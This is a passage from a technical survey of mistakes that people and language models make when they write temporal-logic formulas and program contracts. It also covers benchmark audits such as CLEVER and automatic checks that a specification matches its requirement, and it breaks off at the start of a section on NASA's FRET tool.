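In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with five new sets of answers. Writing formulas was the hardest task in all five. At a research symposium on temporal logic, 34% of the formulas were wrong, although many participants had only 15 minutes for the whole survey. Students on a specialised course in Britain got 21% wrong one year and 25% the next. American students who had read a textbook but had no lecture on LTL got 66% wrong.

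These rates come from different sets of questions, so they don't rank the groups precisely, but they do show that no single error rate describes everyone. The strongest evidence is the first group of British students, who answered 92% of questions correctly across all three tasks when they took the earlier LTL survey as homework after one lecture.

The American beginners also made an error that did not appear in rounds 2 to 4 of the original study. They took X(X(X(Red))) to mean three red states in a row, when it constrains only the state three steps ahead. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", eleven answers were G(¬X(X(X(Red)))). This formula forbids red in every state from the fourth onwards and allows it in all of the first three.

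Errors also arise because many real traces end, such as the log of a program that has finished. LTL has a version for finite traces with the same operators, but a formula can change meaning between the two versions. For example, G(Red → X(¬Red ∧ X(Red))) makes a red light blink on an infinite trace. Seven answers missed that it rules out the red light altogether on a finite trace, because every red state requires another one two steps later and the trace eventually ends.

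*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that uses the list of misconceptions to generate wrong options for multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. These shares partly reflect the tutor's design, since users can only pick errors already on its list and get more practice on their weak points. The tutor will probably miss the belief that the second part of "until" need not happen, because its rule for that belief produces only formulas equivalent to the correct one.

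The list may also be far from complete. Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, had a language model propose general repair rules for students' formulas, then used a program to check how many mistakes each rule would correct. The rules explained 84% of 6,106 mistakes in simple logic without time, but only 36% of 7,210 in computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that deals with branching futures. Mistakes about time seem to be more varied, or at least harder to undo with a single repair.

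All these studies used tiny examples. Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer formulas hide many more problems. This is plausible because a real requirement can combine several of the patterns that people got wrong one at a time. But an engineer at work knows what the system is for and can ask a colleague, while the participants worked with abstract lights and had no software to check what their formulas meant. Even with such software, if the engineer builds the same misunderstanding into both the system and the formula, the checker finds no conflict.

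Expert review of a formula can't be relied on to catch errors, because readers have the same misconceptions about "until" as writers. In the robot-game experiment in *STL* (2023), the experts also overestimated how easy such formulas are to interpret. Concrete behaviours may be easier to judge, as Prasad, Austen and colleagues found in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) when they had users rate example scenarios instead of choosing between formulas.

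## Errors language models make when they write formal specifications

Someone who needs a temporal logic formula can now ask a language model for one. The prompt usually contains the requirement, some notes on the formal language and a few worked examples. It may also set the names to use, because software that compares formulas treats *red* and *light_is_red* as different even when they mean the same thing. For a program specification, the prompt contains a function's name, its inputs and a comment on what the function should do, and the model returns conditions that software can check.

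### How evaluators score the result

The usual test of a model's formula is whether it is equivalent to a reference formula that a person has written for the same text. Software checks whether each formula implies the other, in which case they allow the same behaviours. If only one implication holds, the model's formula is too permissive or too strict compared with the reference. Any error in the reference distorts the result, and a formula that captures a different but defensible reading of the text fails. For programs, equivalence can also be so hard to prove in general that a failed proof reveals little about the specification. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reduces this problem by inserting the inputs and outputs of trusted test cases into the specification, so that the statements to prove are more concrete.

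Evaluators can also test a specification against programs. It should accept the behavior of a correct program and reject altered versions that contain a bug. Both checks are needed, because a specification that allows everything accepts every correct program. A specification that passes both may still accept an incorrect program that the evaluators didn't test.

A person or another language model can instead read the specification and judge it. This requires no reference and can allow for ambiguity. But people misread LTL too, as Greenman and colleagues found, and a model may miss an error it would have made itself.

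### Scores for translation into LTL

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven mostly older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated 447 English sentences into linear temporal logic (LTL). Of these sentences, 306 were derived from *Little Tricky Logic* and the rest from textbooks. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and only about half followed the grammar of LTL. The best result, 72%, came from Claude Sonnet when it built the formula out of Python objects, one for each operator, instead of writing it as text.

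Newer models scored higher in Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. Six models each translated 15 requirements from seven real requirements documents five times, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right in 83% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 75% and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, in 63%.

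Other researchers have added software around the model. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes Req2LTL, which uses an intermediate language between the English and the formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around small models that a company can run on its own computers. The system retrieves similar examples for the prompt and forces the output to follow a grammar.

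| Model or system | Published | Requirements | Scoring | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2025 | 112 from two aerospace systems | Reference | 44% |
| Req2LTL | 2025 | Aerospace requirements | Reference | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 2026 | 70 common patterns | Reference | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B in the best version of LTLGuard | 2026 | The same 70 | Reference | 79% |
| Seven models, average | April 2026 | 447 short sentences | Reference | 24% |
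| Claude 4.5, vocabulary fixed | April 2026 | 56 of the sentences from *Little Tricky Logic* | Reference | 46–54% |
| Six models, first attempt | August 2026 | 15 from real documents | By hand | 63–83% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the test sentences and the scoring differ. Andresel and colleagues measured the effect of scoring alone. On 36 difficult sentences, their system scored 50% when only the benchmark's own reading counted as correct and 64% when plausible alternatives also counted. One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could refer to moments when neither a nor b holds or to moments when at least one of them doesn't. The score rose to 75%, with only the benchmark's reading accepted, when the system could retrieve examples that closely resembled the test sentences, so a good result can come partly from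 having seen the pattern before.

### What the wrong formulas have in common

Models, like people, often write formulas that are too permissive. In one run by Danso and colleagues, Claude 4.5's percentages correspond to 54 comparable formulas, of which 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were only too permissive, 4 were only too strict and 11 were both. Danso and colleagues describe a tendency towards over-specification in their main results, but by their own definitions, slightly more formulas were only too permissive (about 10%) than only too strict (about 7%). The most common cause was a temporal operator in the wrong place or with the wrong scope.

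In the hand-judged study, two of the 15 requirements account for about two-fifths of the wrong formulas. One stated that manual override is allowed except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 5 of 30 attempts were right. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula of this form:

G((Automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X(Override))

The formula requires the override to be available in normal conditions. When EMCON or HERO applies, the "if" condition is false, so the formula is true whatever the system does. A system that always permits the override therefore satisfies the formula, even though the exception was the reason for writing the sentence.

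The other difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Of 30 attempts, 8 were right, and many formulas covered one role but left out the other. All 30 attempts were right for a longer requirement, which was to retry a failed connection until one of several events occurs. Its parts correspond closely to "if" and "until" in LTL, whereas permissions and exceptions have to be worked out.

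Across all requirements, the most common faults were leaving out part of the text (32 cases) and defining an elementary statement badly (29). In 23 cases the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa also counted some style faults, such as defining a statement that the formula never uses, so the share of formulas with the wrong meaning may be somewhat lower than their scores suggest.

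Small changes in wording can also change the formula a model writes. Andresel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B six sentences of the same form, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every message is eventually delivered". It wrote the right formula, G(*p* → F(*q*)), for three of them. For the other three, about a message, an order and a task, it wrote G(F(*q*)), which requires, for example, that deliveries keep happening forever. A system can satisfy this formula even if it loses a message, as long as it keeps delivering others, but it violates the formula if nobody ever sends it a message.

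### Why a formula can parse and still be wrong

Among Newcomb and Ochoa's 450 formulas, only two had a syntax error that counted against them. The older models made more syntax errors, but a parser can catch these by checking, for example, that every bracket closes and that U has something on both sides. Because these rules are the same for every requirement, software can enforce them while the model is writing, or return the parser's error message and ask the model to try again. But G(F(Red)) and F(G(Red)) are both valid LTL, and a parser can't determine which is right because it checks only the formula, not the sentence being translated.

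In Andresel and colleagues' results, a high parse rate was a poor guide to whether formulas were correct. Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, wrote formulas that parsed in 51% of cases and were correct in 31%. With the grammar in the prompt and the output forced to follow it, 86% parsed but only 27% were correct. Adding similar worked examples raised the correct share to 67%. Part of the drop from 31% to 27% came from the grammar in the prompt, which lowered both figures when used without enforcement.

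Ma and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the elementary statements in the aerospace requirements but combined them correctly in only 49 of 112 cases. In Req2LTL, the model therefore fills in a tree that records when a requirement applies, what the elementary statements are and how they relate. Fixed rules then turn the tree into a formula, which guarantees that the formula parses. But if the model puts a condition in the wrong branch, the formula will contain the same mistake.

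One of their examples also shows how much depends on the reference. While an aircraft uses two navigation modules, an input angle must be the weighted average of their values, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. These are the two formulas:

- GPT-4o: G((Dual ∧ ¬Single ∧ ¬GPS) → Average)
- Reference: G(Dual → (Average U (Single ∨ GPS)))

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong, partly because it lacks "until" (U). But the reference formula fits a misconception that Greenman and colleagues found in people, who thought the second part of U need not happen. If both modules keep working and GPS never returns, the system can meet every requirement in the English and still violate the reference. GPT-4o's formula allows that case, so it seems to be the better translation.

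### Contracts for programs

A function's contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes an acceptable output. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a Python function that should return the largest prime factor of a number. An earlier system had produced only a postcondition, which required the result to be prime and to divide the input. This accepts 2 as the answer for 12, although the right answer is 3. Because there was also no precondition requiring the input to be greater than 1, a verifier reported that the correct program violated the specification for the input 1.

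Richter and Wehrheim gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5 a function's signature and description, but not its code, and asked for a full contract. They then used a verifier to check whether the contract raised false alarms on a correct program. They call a contract without false alarms "sound", which roughly matches what Dai and colleagues call "complete". They also had ChatGPT write programs from the same description and checked whether the contract rejected the faulty ones.

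Dai and colleagues, citing Richter and Wehrheim's October 2025 study, report that only 39.5% of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarms rejected every altered program. A contract fails this test if it misses even one altered program, and some may have failed because the verifier didn't find a violation. Richter and Wehrheim conclude that the contracts distinguish buggy programs from correct ones well enough to be useful. This is compatible with the low figure if the purpose is to find some bugs, but missed bugs are a greater concern for someone who relies on a program because it satisfies its contract.

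Later models do well on shorter pieces of text. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (July 2026), Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali asked models to formalize single conditions on Java methods, such as that after an insertion at a valid index, the list holds the new element there. One typical error was to require the index to be less than the old length of the list, which leaves out insertion at the end. Claude Opus 4.8's first attempt was equivalent to the reference in 91% of the 96 tasks, and GPT-5.5's was in 89%. Three open models scored between 75% and 77%.

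These tasks may be easier than ones based on ordinary code comments, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the English descriptions from the reference conditions. The open model GPT-oss scored 85% on the full set of generated descriptions and 74% on descriptions that a person wrote for three other classes.

Liu and colleagues also included 66 conditions that were deliberately wrong for the program. The models were supposed to formalize these as written, so that a test could expose the mistake. GPT-oss did this in 55% of cases on the first attempt, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder in 17%. They attribute the drop to a tendency to produce conditions that look true of the program. A model with this tendency may silently correct a slip in the text, but if a programmer has misunderstood the code, it also hides the misunderstanding that the check was meant to reveal.

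The risk is greater when the model sees the code. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro descriptions of programming problems and human solutions in C, without revealing which solutions were wrong. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because it doesn't do what the description requires. Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because it described what the faulty code did. Asking the models to work out the requirement before looking at the code did not fully solve the problem.

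Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning about a program in plain English predicted its correctness better than the formal method did. The comparison treated every failure to verify as a verdict that the program was wrong, so correct programs with difficult proofs also counted against the formal method. Evaluations that assume correct code tend to treat a passed verification as a sign of a good specification, and the result is still a warning against doing so.

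### The audit of the CLEVER benchmark

Most of these scores depend on the references being right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters tested whether they are in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), using the CLEVER benchmark. CLEVER has 161 short programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. For each task, a model reads an English description, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written one. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best models completed the specification stage for 3 tasks and the whole process for 1.

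Sosso and colleagues ran the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each working as an agent that could run Lean and revise its attempts. When an agent could not prove two specifications equivalent, it had to report either that one was wrong, with an argument or counterexample, or that both were defensible readings. Sosso and colleagues took the final verdicts from three rounds with Claude, which they inspected for mistakes.

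They judged 80 of the 161 human-written references erroneous and found a faulty helper function in one further task. In 65 of the remaining 80 tasks, at least one of Claude's specifications was equivalent to a sound reference. In 13, the reference was sound but followed a different defensible reading, and in 2, Claude produced no valid specification. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one, accepted all of them and is correcting the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not count towards the result, had between them flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 faulty tasks.

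The 80 references contain twelve types of error. Five references have two types, so the counts add up to 85.

| Error | What goes wrong | References |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then" | "The list is non-empty and the result is its maximum" is impossible to satisfy for an empty list | 15 |
| Missing brackets | Lean groups the conditions differently from what the writer intended | 12 |
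| Too wide a range of inputs | The condition covers impossible cases, such as a list of negative length | 7 |
| Natural-number arithmetic | In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, and division rounds down | 4 |
| Reading past the end of a list | Lean returns a default value, which weakens the condition | 4 |
| Mixed types | A conversion between kinds of number makes the condition impossible | 3 |
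| Empty alternative | One side of an "or" is trivially true | 3 |
| Empty "there exists" | Something irrelevant, such as the empty set, satisfies it | 2 |
| Wrong meaning | The formula describes a different operation or property | 21 |
| Missing constraint | The specification omits a condition such as the order of the output | 8 |
| Missing special case | Nothing covers, for example, zero or an empty list | 4 |
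| Extra constraint | The specification demands something the description doesn't | 2 |

The first eight types affect 48 references, where the writer may well have understood the task but written Lean that meant something else. The last four types affect 34 references and could occur in any formal language.

Proving programs correct would not have exposed many of these errors. Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the reference specification in 34 of the 81 faulty tasks. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 tasks with a type of error that weakens the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so success in the later steps can make it look sound.

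### Valid specifications and accepted ones

Sosso and colleagues counted a specification as valid if the checking agent judged it an admissible reading of the description, and as accepted if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference specification, the test CLEVER itself uses. The table shows how many tasks each model succeeded on at least once, in three rounds for Claude and two for the others.

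| Model | Valid, all 161 tasks | Accepted, all 161 tasks | Valid, 80 tasks with sound references | Accepted, 80 tasks with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 63 | 44 |

For 92 tasks, Claude produced a valid specification but no accepted one. In 79 of these, the reference or its helper function was faulty. In the other 13, the reference was sound and the difference was mostly a matter of interpretation. Such differences often involve edge-case inputs. Others come from ambiguous wording, as in a task that requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

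More attempts helped only a little. Sosso and colleagues took 105 tasks where Claude's specification had not been accepted in the previous round and asked it to write all the admissible readings of each. Claude wrote 290 specifications, which matched the reference in only 11 tasks.

The figures for valid specifications are less certain than those for faulty references. Another run of the model that wrote each specification judged whether it was valid, and the CLEVER team did not review those judgments. Later attempts to prove programs correct sometimes revealed defects in Claude's specifications that the comparison with the reference had missed. Claude reported faults in its own specifications, usually a missing constraint, in 10 of 161 tasks in the first round and in 2 after Sosso and colleagues added guidance on edge cases and structure.

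An accepted specification can still be wrong. Three specifications from GPT-5.4 and Kimi were accepted because they contained the same error as the reference. Two more, both Claude's, were accepted vacuously. CLEVER requires a proof that every program satisfies either both the model's specification and the reference, or neither. If no program can satisfy either one, this is automatically true, however different the two specifications are.

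A model that wrote a faithful specification for every CLEVER task would therefore fail about half the benchmark, and could raise its score only by repeating the references' mistakes. Such a score measures agreement with the reference, so an evaluator who wants to estimate how often the model is wrong also needs to know how many references are wrong and how many descriptions can be read another way.

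CLEVER's rate of faulty references may not hold for other benchmarks. In earlier experiments, which looked only at proofs about existing programs, Sosso and colleagues found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER tasks but in only 6 of 189 from VERINA, a similar benchmark in Lean. References in LTL are usually shorter and avoid Lean's traps, although the "unless" example shows that they can be wrong too. Before blaming a model for a low score, it is worth examining a sample of the disagreements and recording whether the model or the reference was wrong.

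## Automatic checks that a formal specification matches its text

A project that needs a new specification has no reference formula to compare it with, so automatic checks can use only the requirement, the candidate formula and whatever a machine can produce from the two. The least demanding checks examine the formula alone, while stronger ones compare several attempts at the formula or also use the requirement's text.

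### Parsing and solver checks

A type checker catches some errors that a parser misses, such as a comparison between a number and a list, but many wrong formulas pass both. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash write specifications for two sets of programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the right output in every test and caught every faulty program they had collected. Averaged over three model settings, only 32% of the specifications that parsed were correct on the easier set, HumanEval+, and 19% on the harder one, LiveCodeBench. Formal statements written by people also contain errors of meaning. *ReForm* (2025) reports them in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, two collections of formalized mathematics.

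A solver can examine what a formula means. Given a formula about numbers and true-or-false variables, it looks for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use one in VERIMED, a system for medical-device requirements. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. Many of these have the form "if P, then Q". The solver then answers four questions:

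- Consistency: can all the requirements hold at once?
- Vacuity: can P ever be true? If it can't, the requirement never applies.
- Violatability: could the machine break the requirement at all, given basic facts such as that flow rates are never negative?
- Redundancy: do the other requirements already guarantee this one?

The 64 formulas were consistent, none was vacuous and all could be violated, but two were redundant. One requires the machine to bypass the patient's filter when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity stay in that range, so a machine that meets every requirement never needs the bypass. An engineer who deleted the bypass requirement as redundant would remove the protection for when the machine fails to control the conductivity. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason to examine a requirement,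 not as proof that it is unnecessary.

None of the four questions involves the English text. To see what they miss, Hall and Eiers replaced each requirement in turn with a faulty version. For example, one requirement says the machine should disconnect and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. All 64 altered sets were still consistent. The system detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty formula with the original, which a project can't do if the faulty formula is the only one it has.

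Vacuity checks began in model checking, where software tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", or G(request → F(acknowledgment)). A system that never produces a request satisfies this formula vacuously. To detect this, the checker replaces F(acknowledgment) with "false" and tests the system again. If the system still passes, it never produces a request, and acknowledgments played no part in the first result. The paper quotes IBM researchers who found in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

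*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies a similar check to theorems in Lean. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the assumptions usually contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. One theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase, which is impossible for a complete list. Every language-model judge tested accepted this translation, and only the vacuity check caught the error.

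Such cases are rare, though, and the full check needs a finished proof. On ProofNet, where there were no proofs, a simpler version flagged four statements, but only one of them was among the 204 labelled incorrect.

### Voting among samples

A formula can be consistent and have a real effect but still not match the text. One response is to generate many formulas with a model, use a solver to group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group. This works if the model's mistakes differ from one another, because the correct formulas are all in one group while the wrong ones form small groups.

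Voting can fail when a model often repeats the same mistake, as happened on HumanEval/135. This task, from the first section, is to find the last position where a list descends, or return −1 if there is none. Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, and only five were correct, so the vote chose the mistake. A bigger vote would make the mistake more likely to win. If 8 in 30 and 5 in 30 are the model's true rates, 300 samples would give the mistake about 80 votes and the right answer about 50.

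Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this outside formal specification, with 15 models answering legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The result shows that a panel of models can fail together, but the vote included weak models, and wrong answers are more likely to match when models choose from a few fixed options than when they write formulas.

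Disagreement among translations is more useful, because it can reveal an ambiguous text. VERIMED samples five translations of each requirement, and the solver looks for a situation in which two of them differ. This flagged 12 of the 64 hemodialysis requirements. Two of these set the limit for detecting air in the blood, at 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

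The model then rewrites a flagged requirement until its translations agree, and the user reviews the result. The translations agreed for all 12 requirements, but not always because the model had clarified the requirement. In one requirement, for a pump that delivers anticoagulant, it changed "at the set rate or set volume" to "at exactly the set rate". The translations then agreed because the model had removed an option that the author allowed. A user who sees only the new wording could easily approve it, because it is clear and precise.

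### Back-translation and claimcheck

Neither a solver nor a vote compares the finished formula with the requirement. The obvious way to do so is to show both to a language model and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that this gives the answer away, since a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting. Their tool claimcheck therefore uses two models:

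1. The first receives the formal text and any definitions needed to read it, but not the requirement. It describes in plain English what the formal text guarantees.
2. The second, the judge, receives the requirement and this description, but not the formal text. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and, if they don't, names the difference.

In one example, a program should remove the first element of an array. The contract instead requires the result to equal the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge easily detected that this removes the last element instead of the first.

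To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are 362 Dafny contracts and 2,872 theorem statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by introducing errors into correct ones, but then a judge can score well just by detecting signs of editing. Amster and colleagues therefore included 1,029 formal texts that they rewrote without changing the meaning, for instance by adding a double negation. These count as faithful, so a judge that rejects anything odd-looking gets them wrong.

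The score is macro recall, which is the average of the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of faulty pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
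| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge has the same list. Most of the remaining gain of 4 to 6 points comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single call with the list caught 95.9%. A project that would rather do extra review than miss an error might prefer the single call for Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the 182 faulty contracts, all of which pass Dafny's own verifier.

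Tests of other versions of the tool support hiding the requirement from the first model. When that model could see the requirement, the overall score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of faulty pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, apparently because its descriptions had started to echo the requirement. Removing the description from the judge that sees the formal text lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites off the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the tool was not simply relying on a list of the benchmark's answers.

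The gain nearly disappears with the strongest judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a plain single call, and with back-translation it scored within a point of its single call with the list. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker judge, gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain single call. These comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the formal text. That version did worse with Sonnet, so a strong judge might gain more from the blind version. The benchmark also leaves a strong judge little room to improve. In Isabelle and Rocq, most faulty statements are plain negations of the correct one, which are easy to spot.

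Translating a formal condition back into English can hide errors. In the list-insertion task from Liu and colleagues, one candidate condition failed with an error when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "nothing". In the English description, the element at the given index "equals the inserted element", which matched the requirement, so the judge gave it a perfect score. Running the condition on random inputs exposed the problem. Across all their candidates, the back-translation score ranked a correct condition above a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge that saw both texts and 50% for guessing.

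### Round trips and why they can preserve an error

In a round-trip check, a model formalizes the requirement, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, so the final comparison rests on a proof rather than a model's assessment. But the solver doesn't compare either formula with the original requirement.

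Suppose the first translation of the airspeed requirement drops "while flying". An accurate description of the resulting formula won't mention flying, nor will an accurate translation of that description back into a formula. The solver then proves the two formulas equivalent, even though the monitor raises an alarm for a parked aeroplane. The more accurate the model is at the second and third steps, the more reliably the error survives. claimcheck might catch this error because its judge compares the description with the original sentence.

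A round trip can also fail when the first formula is right, because a later step may be wrong. Both problems matter for the results in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When a check failed, a model predicted which step had gone wrong and redid the work from there. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed.

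One author then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. A pass was therefore encouraging and a failure was usually a false alarm, but 25 formulas are too few to give reliable rates. An automatic comparison of the original rules with their English descriptions was less favourable. It classed about 16% of the passing rules as contradicted by their description or unrelated to it, but the small language model that made the comparison is unreliable on legal text.

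All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed VERIMED's round-trip check. Hall and Eiers then applied the system to 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. On the first attempt 135 passed, and the other nine passed after one round of repair. The mismatches included dropped "else" branches and missing conditions from tables.

These results show that the formulas are stable under translation, but not that they are correct. VERIMED's logic describes a single moment, so it can only approximate a requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". Hall and Eiers acknowledge this loss of meaning, which a perfect round-trip score does not reveal.

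### Agreement between two different languages

If a model repeats errors because it keeps building its formula the same way, forcing it to build the formula differently might help. Dai and colleagues do this with pairs of small formal languages made for a single task, which they call contrapuntal languages.

The model first writes ten specifications in an ordinary formal language. A program then cuts them into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages. The cuts are chosen so that both languages can express all ten specifications, but with different structures. For "if *p* then *q*", one language might have a block "if *p* then …" and a block *q*, while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", *p* and *q*. The model then writes ten specifications in each new language. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other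 language.

This worked on HumanEval/135. Both languages contained fragments that limit when −1 is allowed, and the accepted specifications were correct. The table compares the method with voting and round trips on all tasks, with the shares of correct specifications averaged over the three model settings.

| Rule for accepting a specification | Correct among accepted, HumanEval+ | Correct among accepted, LiveCodeBench | Tasks answered, HumanEval+ | Tasks answered, LiveCodeBench |
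|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip gives an equivalent formula | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Largest group of equivalent samples | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Proved agreement between two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

Dai and colleagues report relative gains, averaged over the model settings, of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench over the strongest alternative. About four in ten accepted specifications are still wrong, and the method leaves 70% of HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of LiveCodeBench tasks without an answer. Leaving many tasks unanswered is largely justified, because only 39% and 13% of the tasks, respectively, had a correct specification among the initial samples. Voting and round trips answered far more tasks than that, so they must often have accepted wrong specifications.

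Using two languages reduces the correlation between errors but does not remove it. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25% of cases on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench. For pairs in different languages, the figures were 22% and 6%. The building blocks come from the model's first attempts, so if all of those share a misunderstanding, the specifications in both languages are likely to contain it.

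As with voting, disagreement can be informative. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word, but the description doesn't specify what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "false" for a case like this, while in the other all ten required "true". Among ordinary samples, "true" had won by 13 to 2, so a vote would have selected it without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

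### What the checks leave to people

Combining checks lets fewer errors through but creates more work for reviewers. Mei and Douglas tested a combination of language-model judges, back-translation, vacuity checks and numerical tests on 471 statements, most of them about special functions in mathematics. Of the statements the combination accepted, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 as a single judge. But the combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judge, and those need further review.

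The numerical tests also found errors that no comparison with the text could have found. One source text and its Lean translation contained the same false claim, that a certain bound holds for a whole class of functions. Every judge correctly called the translation faithful. The numerical test exposed the error by trying the function e<sup>z</sup>, for which the claim implies that |z| ≤ C|z|² for some constant C and every z with |z| ≤ 1. This inequality fails for nonzero z close enough to zero.

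Mathematics allows such a test because a claim is true or false whatever its author meant. Most requirements have no such independent standard. If the airspeed requirement contains the wrong number, a faithful formula will still pass every check in this section, because the checks compare the formula only with the text, with other formulas or with itself. They also can't settle whether "true" or "false" was the intended answer for an empty word in HumanEval/154. A solver can only find a case where two readings differ, so that a tool can present it to the user as a question.

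## From logical formulas to running monitors

A formula that has passed every check still has to be turned into a program that runs alongside the system. NASA has built a chain of open-source tools for this, and Perez and colleagues print the airspeed requirement in nearly every form it takes along the way. They present the resulting monitors as faithful to the requirement and do not comment on most of the differences described here, which can be seen by comparing the printed forms.

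### The airspeed requirement in NASA's tools

An engineer first rewrites the sentence in FRETish, the restricted English of NASA's tool FRET. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields.

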